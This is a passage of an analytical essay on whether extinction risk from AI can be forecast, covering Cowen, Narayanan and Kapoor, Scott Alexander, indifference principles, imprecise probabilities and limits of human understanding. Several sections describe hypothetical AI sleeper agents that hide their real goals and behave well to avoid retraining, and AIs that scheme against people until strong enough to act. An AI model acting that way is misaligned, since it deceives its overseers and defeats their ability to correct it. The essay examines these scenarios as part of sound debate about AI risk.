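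This is a fair warning against trusting a story because it is vivid, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. Safety engineers also find it easier to describe how a bridge could fall than why it stands, and they still check the ways it could fall. Catastrophe can also be likely even if each scenario is unlikely, because its probability, like that of survival, is the sum of the probabilities of many scenarios. If we don't know how likely the scenarios are, we don't know that sum either. Scott Alexander soon replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", his name for inferring that all will be well because nothing can be predicted.

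Two months later Cowen discussed the subject with Russ Roberts on Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. According to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen's notice of the episode, he argued that those who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. In the conversation he asked for formal models like those for climate change and Covid, which have stated assumptions and which others can criticize and test against data. Cowen said he had asked well-informed people for a comparable model of how AI would end the world, and that after about twenty years of discussion he could not find one.

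A model of superintelligence would help by showing which assumptions matter most, so that critics could attack those instead of the whole story. But researchers would have no superintelligence to test it on, whereas climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of measurements. Even a perfectly clear model could therefore produce whatever its author assumed.

Cowen's agnosticism should apply to forecasts of benefit too, yet he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He supports this with the example of the printing press, which people would choose again if they could replay history. But they would choose it because they know how it turned out. By Cowen's own account, someone in 1450 could not have predicted the scientific revolution any better than the religious wars.

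Some of his other forecasts fit his position better, because they are short-term and he thinks people can make short-term forecasts. In an interview from before the release of GPT-4, excerpted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he expected AI to write about half of all computer code within two years or so, and to provide tutors in almost every subject within one. He also doubted an AI takeover for a reason unrelated to unpredictability, which was that a language model doesn't think and can't act on the physical world in the way a takeover would require. He was judging the systems of the time. Models now work as agents on tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so his judgment needs new support.

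In April 2025 Cowen said that OpenAI's o3 model already counted as artificial general intelligence. Three months earlier he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, because slow-moving people and institutions would hold it back. This coarse, long-term forecast about a radical technology may well be right, but nobody can consistently make it and also hold that such effects are unforeseeable. Cowen could reply that economists have centuries of data on how technology affects growth and none on how it causes extinction. His objection would then be the narrower one that forecasts of extinction lack a basis in past cases, not that nobody can foresee the future.

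### Extinction probabilities as a basis for policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that narrower case in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a probability estimate, but not to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to companies using the results. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everybody would ask for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to ask the same about AI. They think a forecaster could support her estimate with past cases, a theory, or her own forecasting record.

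Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class, and changing the class might alter the estimate by 20%. Choosing a class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that Greece's possible exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, still belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Proposed classes for extinction by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

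A good theory can make it possible to forecast events that nobody has observed. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can work out how frequency falls as size rises, and extend the pattern to asteroids that would cause a global disaster. Researchers also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters of AI have no comparable theory. Some of them estimate the computing power of the human brain and assume that a machine would need about as much to match human intelligence. Even if that were right, it would not show whether people could control the machine.

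Forecasters must then rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

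The tournament also gives some evidence against Cowen's claim that long argument makes people pessimistic. Its organizers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. This suggests that people's starting assumptions matter more than how long they argue, but the evidence is weak because many participants had presumably met the arguments before.

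Forecasters usually earn trust through their scores on earlier questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that scores can't reveal who exaggerates rare risks. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports less than 1%. They answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what actually happened. If $\varepsilon$ is the lowest probability that G will report, F's average lead works out at about

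$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4} = \frac{0.01^2}{4} = 0.000025$$

per question. Luck makes an average over $N$ questions vary by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, so it hides the lead until $N$ reaches roughly a hundred million. With the Brier score, which penalizes the square of the error, it takes about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both equally and cancel out. F would then have a 95% chance of finishing ahead after about 100,000 questions, or after about 1,100 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. A research group could feasibly ask forecasters about a thousand unlikely coups, epidemics and bank failures, and find out who exaggerates. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting coups may not carry over to forecasting extinction by AI, and nobody can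 test whether it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule may also raise estimates. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates in mind has a reason to report something near the top of it. They specify in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean, so a forecaster who thought 0.01% and 10% equally good estimates should report about 5%. This looks inflated next to 0.01%, but a government that wants to multiply the probability by the harm also needs the mean.

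People who hold this view worry most about multiplying a guessed probability of catastrophe by the number of people who could die. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which might seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. A 0.01% risk amounts to 800,000. A guess could therefore determine whether a government takes drastic action. But even the lower figure would justify a good deal of spending on prevention, so for some policies it doesn't matter much which guess is right.

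### What governments should do without a reliable number

Popper, Cowen, and Narayanan and Kapoor all give reasons to distrust a confident forecast of catastrophe. None of these is a reason to think a good outcome more likely. A government that permits a technology relies on some expectation about it, just as a government that restricts it does. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their essay, a reader asked how they could know that if the risk was so hard to estimate.

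Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection in their essay. They say they examined only the reasons estimates might be too high, because advocates of restrictions use high estimates to justify limiting people's freedom. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction, such as barring a company from releasing its model openly, bears the burden of proof and must offer more than a guess.

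This is a strong argument against basing laws on a survey average. It is weaker when one group's freedom puts others in danger. The authorities can ask the owner of a planned chemical plant for evidence that it is safe, even if the people living nearby can't prove that it will explode. If superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to its development, they too can ask for an explanation, and the developers have no better theory than the forecasters do. The argument also doesn't support the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, which needs its own evidence.

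Cowen is less concerned with the burden of proof, because he doesn't think caution is an option. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that people can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He would rather get the benefits of AI in return for the upheaval, and he prefers American developers to Chinese ones. He still supports research on how to make AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it. But his case for going ahead also depends on forecasts, including forecasts that international cooperation will fail and that AI will help with other threats to human survival.

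In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to spread over decades. They want policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the true risk is negligible. They recommend that governments build resilience by making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. For example, they favor stronger defenses against cyberattacks, incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

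Most people who expect catastrophe would welcome better cyberdefenses too, but they would object that resilience works by learning from failures, and that nobody would recover from the failure they fear most. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, society will meet many smaller failures first and have time to adapt. But the claim that AI will spread slowly is also a forecast, and they support it by comparing AI to earlier technologies, none of which was smarter than the people who made it.

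## The view that ignorance supports neither safety nor doom

Scott Alexander thinks Cowen drew a hopeful conclusion from a premise that supports no conclusion. He replied to Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He called the step from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. He wrote that people had reasoned this way about advanced AI for years, assuming it was a long way off because they had no idea when it would arrive. Since 2017, AI has moved faster than most of them expected.

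Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so he thought survival about twice as likely. But he wanted people who expect safety to justify that expectation, just as people who expect extinction have to.

### Three readings of Cowen's argument

Alexander couldn't see how Cowen got from uncertainty to reassurance, so he suggested three premises that might connect the two. He tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but hardly anyone would feel safe because of that uncertainty.

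Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so a forecaster should keep to that low base rate unless there is a strong argument against it. Alexander replied that there is no base rate for alien starships, because none has ever come, or for AI more capable than people, because nobody had built it. A forecaster can use a broader reference class, but different classes lead to opposite estimates. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. The estimate is near 100% if the class is intelligent species that gave rise to more intelligent ones, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. By Alexander's count this has happened about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor.

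Neither record is long enough to justify exactly 0% or 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each kind. No extinctions in 100 inventions then becomes 1/102, or about 1%, and 12 in 12 becomes 13/14, or about 93%. A forecaster who gives both classes equal weight gets 47%, and one who gives the successor species a tenth of the weight gets 10%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the weights, which the records don't provide.

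Each record is also a doubtful guide to AI. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so the record of past inventions would show no extinctions even if inventions were very dangerous. People could design an AI, test it, and decide whether to release it, but *Homo habilis* did none of these things with its successor, *Homo erectus*. Alexander reports that LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and say the only winning move is not to play. He himself concludes that Cowen needs an argument for preferring one class to another, and hasn't given one.

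Cowen may instead have meant that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of the many ways the future could go. Alexander applied this reasoning to the starship, whose aliens might want to study us, buy uranium for their reactor, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. By this reasoning, anyone who can think of 99 such endings can put the chance that the aliens kill everyone at 1%, and thinking of another hundred would lower it to half a percent, even though nobody has learned anything about the ship. The calculation works only if the endings are equally likely and equally specific. Alexander asked whether the aliens wanting to study us should count as one ending, the same as their religion requiring them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years.

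The last possibility is that Cowen gives a danger a probability of zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compared this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors found no studies of whether the virus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, although they also had no evidence that it couldn't. A lack of proof sometimes justifies a low estimate. If nobody has shown that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most drugs don't. But that estimate comes from experience with other drugs, and people have no such experience with starships or superintelligence.

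### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Alexander also proposed a rule for people who know nothing about a question. Someone asked whether bloxors are greeblic, where both words are invented, should answer 50%. Anyone who gives a different number must be relying on some information and should say what it is. By this rule, Cowen should explain what he is relying on, because calling extinction a "distant possibility" suggests a number well below 50%. But the 50% answer depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes, so it isn't neutral either.

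Suppose someone knows nothing about AI and gives every outcome on her list the same probability. If the list is "everyone dies" and "somebody survives", she puts the risk of extinction at 50%. If she divides survival into 99 outcomes, as Alexander did with the aliens, she gets 1%. If she leaves survival as one outcome and divides extinction into 99, such as death by virus, by heat or by famine, she gets 99%. She knows equally little each time. Alexander rejected the 1% because it depends on assuming, without evidence, that the items on a list are equally likely, but his own 50% depends on the same assumption about a list of two.

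John Maynard Keynes named this assumption the principle of indifference in 1921 and warned that it could lead to contradictions. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells his example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. Since there is no reason to prefer red to not red, the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each. The three probabilities then add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

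Alexander answered objections like this in a later post for his subscribers. According to a commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a forum thread, he limited the rule to elementary propositions, so that it covers "bloxors are greeblic" but not "bloxors are greeblic and bloxors are grue". Another commenter asked how anyone could tell whether a proposition is elementary without understanding its words. Norton objects that some questions have no smallest parts to be indifferent about. Colors, for example, form a continuous spectrum, and any stretch of it can be split again.

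Measured quantities cause trouble even when everyone agrees on the range. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes a factory, invented by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are. The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster knows only that superintelligence is between 5 and 20 years away and that progress toward it is steady. If she treats all arrival times as equally likely, the chance that it comes within 10 years is

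$$\frac{10-5}{20-5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

She could just as well be indifferent about the speed of progress, which lies between a twentieth and a fifth of the remaining distance per year. Arriving within 10 years requires a speed of at least a tenth, so the chance is now

$$\frac{0.2-0.1}{0.2-0.05} = \frac{2}{3}$$

People who agree on 50% for a single case can also disagree widely about how many cases are true overall. One commenter in the thread pointed out that if each of 100 bloxors has an independent 50% chance of being greeblic, there is only about a 0.004% chance that 70 or more are. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors would then be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic, which is a very confident belief. Another commenter replied that the cases needn't be independent, because the forecaster may not know what proportion of bloxors are greeblic. If she thinks every total from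 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance, but the chance of 70 or more is about 31%.

Alexander defended his rule again in the 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and needn't describe how much someone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way. But he also wrote that people object to 50% for AI because they know quite a lot, for example that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. If so, the rule hardly ever applies to superintelligence. Alexander's criticism of Cowen doesn't depend on the rule, because it requires only that people base their estimates on what they do know.

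### Where Alexander's 33% came from

Alexander did not use the rule to reach his own estimate. He had explained that estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), mostly by considering which systems will arrive first. He argued that an AI that could kill everyone would have to invent superweapons alone and in secret while people tried to stop it, so it would need to be smarter than any human genius. Before it arrives, people should have weaker AIs, perhaps millions of them as smart as Einstein, that mostly do what people ask. These AIs could work openly, with as much computing power and data as people can give them, on making later systems safe or on vaccines against engineered viruses. He thought they would probably be good enough to prevent a disaster before any AI could cause one.

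He also said this might fail because the helpers could be sleeper agents. An AI trained to make cake might really want some strange crystal of sugar and fat, and know that people would retrain it if it started making crystals. It would keep making cake until it had a chance to make crystals instead. If many of the weaker AIs were like this, asking them for protection would be like forming an anti-Soviet military unit out of Soviet spies.

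Alexander listed six questions on which the hopeful and the gloomy versions differ. He asked how single-mindedly the weaker AIs will pursue their goals, whether they will side with each other against people, and whether people can check a safety solution that they couldn't have invented. The other three were how hard superweapons are to make, whether progress will be gradual, and how people will react if they catch a few sleeper agents. He was hopeful about most of these, but not very hopeful about the last. He imagined AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s and AI that could kill everyone in the 2040s. A shorter gap would give the helpers less time, so his estimate also depends on his guess about these dates.

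These questions are much more useful than the 50% rule, because people can look for evidence about each one. But no calculation leads from the answers to 33%, and Alexander admitted he went back and forth more than he could justify. In 2024 he gave 20% for extinction by 2100. Other people who had thought hard about the subject disagreed by much more. His 2023 post lists 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10–20% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and more than 90% for Yudkowsky.

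### The mirror error

If people can't understand a superintelligence, they can't rule out that it will kill them, but they need a further premise to conclude that it will. Similarly, not knowing what aliens want is no evidence that they want to destroy the Earth. Some people overlook this and mistakenly go from "we cannot understand it" to "it will surely kill us".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer further premises, about the resources that capable agents seek and developers' poor control over what training produces. Other arguments come closer to the mirror error. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out one that is close to MIRI's point that most possible goals would be very bad for people. According to this argument, the AI will probably want something that kills us unless there is a good reason to think that training selects strongly for the few goals compatible with human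 survival. Like the argument about the starship, it treats each outcome as equally likely, but it counts the bad outcomes instead of the good ones.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a narrower version of the argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had analyzed. In this version, AIs will secretly scheme against people because a wide variety of goals would give them a reason to. Belrose and Pope reply that by the same reasoning neural networks should never work on new data. A network can memorize its training examples and fail on everything else in far more ways than it can learn the general pattern, but trained networks often do learn the pattern. Training evidently favors some solutions over others, so simply counting them is a poor guide to which one it will produce.

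This reply doesn't show that training favors goals that are safe for people. Carlsmith himself had warned against treating the possibilities as equally likely without first considering which ones training tends to produce. But once people have evidence about that, they can argue from it directly, and the vast number of possible goals adds little to the argument.

Some sceptics accept that there are real arguments for doom but think that anyone who puts the risk at 80% or more trusts those arguments too much. Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, takes this view in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023). Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning that use untested concepts. Many of these concepts date from the 2000s, when people pictured an AI quite unlike today's neural networks. Some of the old worries, such as an AI that hides its intentions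 until it is strong enough to act, may still apply, but Sempere isn't sure which ones or how far. Sempere also suspects that the available arguments are a biased sample. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for danger, while people who found it absurd moved on to other things, so nobody has put as much work into the case against. Sempere still takes the risk seriously, and estimated the chance of doom at around 10%.

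In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania takes the arithmetic that Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement applies to a single takeover story and applies it to the whole case for doom. If any one of ten objections would refute the case, and each has a 20% chance of being right, the case has about an 11% chance of surviving. The calculation assumes that the objections are independent, and the result depends heavily on how many Hanania counts. Five objections would leave a 33% chance of doom, and twenty would leave 1%. Someone who expects doom can use the same arithmetic to reach 89% by listing ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 20% chance. Sempere leans toward seeing the risk as a chain in which every step must hold, but thinks a forecaster should probably give some weight to the many-routes view too.

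### Ranges instead of single numbers

If the evidence doesn't support any particular number, a forecaster could decline to choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes theories that represent a person's belief by a set of probabilities, and compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. If the evidence is compatible with every figure from 1% to 30%, the forecaster believes only that the risk is somewhere in that range.

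Giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number can show whether someone knows the odds are even or doesn't know the odds. Someone who has watched a fair coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should put the chance of heads at 50%, while someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias could give the whole range from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who thinks two outcomes are equally likely should favor one after the slightest new evidence for it, but a forecaster with a wide range may still be unable to say which is more likely. Norton goes further and argues that a probability can't represent complete ignorance at all. A completely ignorant person should give "exactly one coin shows heads" the same support as "only the first coin shows heads", although the first is true whenever the second is, and ordinary probabilities don't allow this for every outcome at once.

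People can update a range of probabilities by updating each one in it. Suppose researchers find evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. That evidence multiplies the odds of extinction by three, so 1% becomes about 3% and 30% becomes about 56%. But a range from 0% to 100% stays the same however much evidence comes in, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Someone who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to exclude some probabilities at the start, and needs a reason to exclude them.

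Whether the width of the range matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government thinks the chance that superintelligence will kill all eight billion people is somewhere between 1% and 30%. It can pay for an inspection program that would cut the risk by a hundredth of its size, or spend the same money on hospitals and save 400,000 lives. The program would save an average of 800,000 lives if the risk is 1% and 24 million if it is 30%. Because the program would save more lives on average than the hospitals anywhere in the range, officials who disagree about the risk can still agree to fund it.

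Now suppose the government is considering a ten-year ban on training more capable systems. The ban would cut the risk by a quarter, but it would also delay medical discoveries that would have saved 100 million lives. It would save an average of 20 million lives if the risk is 1% and 600 million if it is 30%. The benefit equals the cost when the risk is

$$p^* = \frac{100\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion} \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = 5\%$$

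This break-even point is inside the range, so the government can't decide from the range alone. The break-even point for the inspection program is 0.5%, which is below the range. Officials can work out a policy's break-even point before they argue about probabilities, and in some cases they won't need to argue.

Some philosophers think a rational person shouldn't be left undecided like this. Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is certain to win 5. But a person whose probability for heads ranges from 0% to 100% has no clear reason to take either bet by itself, so she might turn down both. Elga concluded that people should have precise probabilities. Others pointed out that some rules for deciding with ranges forbid turning down both bets, which Elga has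 acknowledged. Critics say those rules give odd advice in other cases.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

The two policy examples assume that the government knows how much each measure would reduce the risk. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people often can't tell whether such measures do more good than harm. DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean that many possible consequences of our actions haven't occurred to us in much detail, or at all. The clerk with the card index was in this position. Even the consequences that people have thought of, such as "AI takes over", cover too many different futures for anyone to evaluate one by one.

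A pause in AI development might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. But careless developers might ignore it and get ahead of careful ones, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Someone could weigh all this and still be unable to say whether a pause would make extinction more or less likely. Suppose a pause might either cut the risk by a quarter or raise it by a tenth. A pause that raises the risk does harm whether the risk started at 1% or 30%, so narrowing that range wouldn't settle whether to adopt one.

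DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unforeseen effects will be good or bad on balance is no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly. The 50% rule fails for the same reason. People who assume that the effects cancel out also have to drop that assumption as soon as they discover a new effect. However, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for trying to improve the far future.

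DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to people who want to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space and time. They would have to compare, for example, a galaxy settled by humans with one settled by AIs. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgment in everyday matters, because they understand how things work and have succeeded in similar cases before. A government that wants its citizens to survive the next thirty years falls between these two cases. It doesn't have to compare galaxies, but it has never managed the arrival of a superintelligence, so it has no past successes to show that it can reliably judge which policies would help.

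## Whether human understanding has a ceiling like the chimpanzee's

DiGiovanni's worry about unforeseen consequences would be less serious if people could understand those consequences once somebody explained them. The clerk with the card index needed only one sentence about copies that disagree, but no explanation would have helped the chimpanzee. Several writers think humans will always be able to understand such explanations, as the clerk could. They call the chimpanzee analogy false because people, unlike chimpanzees, can already understand abstract ideas.

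### Language as a step from zero to one

Vinding describes two differences between people and chimpanzees that seem to be all or nothing. Unlike chimpanzees, people can state complex ideas in a symbolic language, and they improve on the tools their ancestors left them. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences and argues that nobody can repeat such a step, only add to it. For example, physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly, which would be a small gain compared with going from no physics to the physics we have.

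Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to a prediction that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. People can understand abstract ideas and have studied computers, brains and animal behavior, so he expects them to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. The technologist Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around an entire star. People can already calculate how much computing it could do before the star died. They also know that no message can travel faster than light, so sending a question from such a computer to another at the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years.

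These calculations show the limits of what a machine could do, but a forecaster usually wants to know which of the possible things it will do. Physicists in 1930 knew most of the laws that govern a silicon chip, but they could not have described what people would use chips for.

People also decided which abilities count as steps from zero to one. A chimpanzee listing everything important a mind can do would leave out language. If people completely lack some further ability, they would leave it out for the same reason. Vinding's argument establishes that language can appear for the first time only once, but not that it was the last step of its kind.

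Vinding argues more convincingly that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees built up through culture, over thousands of years, and wasn't the direct result of a better brain. Early humans presumably could have learned modern mathematics, but nobody was there to teach it. Someone who expects a machine to leap ahead just because it has a better "brain" may therefore be misreading human history. But a culture is useful only to a brain that can take it in. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught them signs, and none of them learned physics. A machine might likewise be able to learn from a body of knowledge that people couldn't use.

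Vinding also uses chess to question Yudkowsky's diagram, in which the village idiot and Einstein almost touch and most of the line lies beyond them. A human beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen has reached 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would be rated around 3,600. On these figures, people span most of the scale in chess. Computers also took more than forty years to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. The 3,600 figure is doubtful, because some lists already rate the strongest programs above it, though those lists use a different baseline. And if the gap is about 700 points, Carlsen would still score less than 2% against the best possible player.

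Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of a line. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and that the mixture differs between species. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Vinding mentions that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects engineers to build many kinds of AI, each better than people at some things and worse at others, because every design involves trade-offs.

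Kelly is right that no single number can rank all minds, but we can still compare two minds. If a machine were better than people at every ability that affected who got their way, it wouldn't matter that those abilities couldn't be combined into one score. It might not even need to be better at all of them, since chimpanzees have good working memory and still lost forests to people. Kelly's view also doesn't make forecasting much easier, because a mind with a very different mixture of abilities might be harder to understand than a faster version of our own.

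### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch gives a more general reason to think that human understanding has no ceiling. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that humans are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. The idea comes from computer science, where Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. A supercomputer is faster than a laptop and stores more, but both can do the same kinds of calculation. Deutsch thinks the same is true of explanation, so that any mind able to invent and criticize explanations can in principle understand all of them.

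Deutsch uses this to answer the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that more speed and memory could not supply, part of the world would be forever inexplicable to them, and he considers believing that no better than believing in the supernatural.

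Turing's result about calculation is a theorem, but Deutsch's argument also requires explanation to be universal, which is a conjecture. Someone who can carry out any calculation may still be unable to understand some things. A person who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand, for example, would produce all the right moves without learning why they were good.

Even if the conjecture is true, it only covers what people could understand with unlimited time and memory. A good student might be able to follow every step of a billion-page explanation, but at a hundred pages a day, reading it would take her about 27,000 years. She would forget each part long before she reached the end, so she could confirm that every step followed from the one before without ever understanding the whole argument. For a government with ten years to prepare for superintelligence, such an explanation would be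 no more useful than one that was impossible to understand.

Deutsch could answer that people would look for a shorter explanation. New concepts often shorten old arguments. The logician Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that some theorems have extremely long proofs in one formal system and short ones in a stronger system. But somebody has to find those concepts first, and there may not be a short explanation for everything a forecaster wants to know. If people leave the long parts of the argument to a computer, they may get the right answer without understanding it.

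### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn think it would be strange if humans could understand everything, because humans are animals. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. He gives the example of a rat in a maze, which can learn to turn left at every second junction but will never learn to turn left at every prime-numbered one. The rat can perceive the maze, but it can't form the concept of a prime number.

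Chomsky argues that limits like this come with our abilities. A child can learn a language from relatively few examples because the child's brain is restricted to certain kinds of grammar. The same restriction would make the child bad at learning a very different kind of language. If our ability to do science works in a similar way, the restrictions that make some theories easy for us to find also keep us from finding others.

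McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it has no way to form the concepts the theory requires. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he argued that humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. People know about consciousness from introspection, which reveals nothing about brain cells, and about brains from their senses, which can't detect experiences in the tissue. McGinn thought neither source could supply a concept that connects the two.

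Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a monkey that can't understand electrons can't understand questions about electrons either. People understand the question about consciousness at least well enough to be puzzled by it, so they aren't in the monkey's position. This is a good reply about consciousness, but it doesn't help with superintelligence, because there the chimpanzee analogy is about questions nobody has been able to ask.

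A long record of failure isn't strong evidence that a question is beyond human understanding. Mathematicians failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, from 1859 until November 2026.

Chomsky's reading of the history of physics is more relevant to forecasting. Seventeenth-century scientists wanted to understand the world as a machine whose parts push one another. In Isaac Newton's theory, gravity acts across empty space. Newton himself thought this absurd, but the theory gave the right answers. Chomsky thinks scientists eventually gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. If he is right, people can predict something well without understanding it in the way they had hoped to. But Newton could check his theory by observing the planets.

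### What chimpanzees can infer

Real chimpanzees reason better than the database example might suggest. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. The tests took place at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*.

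In the first two experiments, the researchers hid food in one of two places. Each of 15 chimpanzees got a clue pointing to one place and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and chose again. A weak clue might be the rattle of a shaken box, and a strong clue a view of the food. Some trials began with the weak clue and others with the strong one.

Suppose a rattle from box A is three times as likely if the food is in A as if it is in B, and the sight of food in box B is twenty times as likely if the food really is in B. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the odds in favor of B after both clues are

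$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = 1 \times \frac{20}{3} \approx 6.7$$

or about 87%, whichever clue came first. A rational chimpanzee that heard the rattle first should therefore switch boxes when it sees the food. One that saw the food first should ignore the rattle and stay.

The chimpanzees mostly followed this pattern. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a talk about the research, reports that they switched more often when the first clue was the weak one. In each experiment, a gap this large would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times if the order had made no difference.

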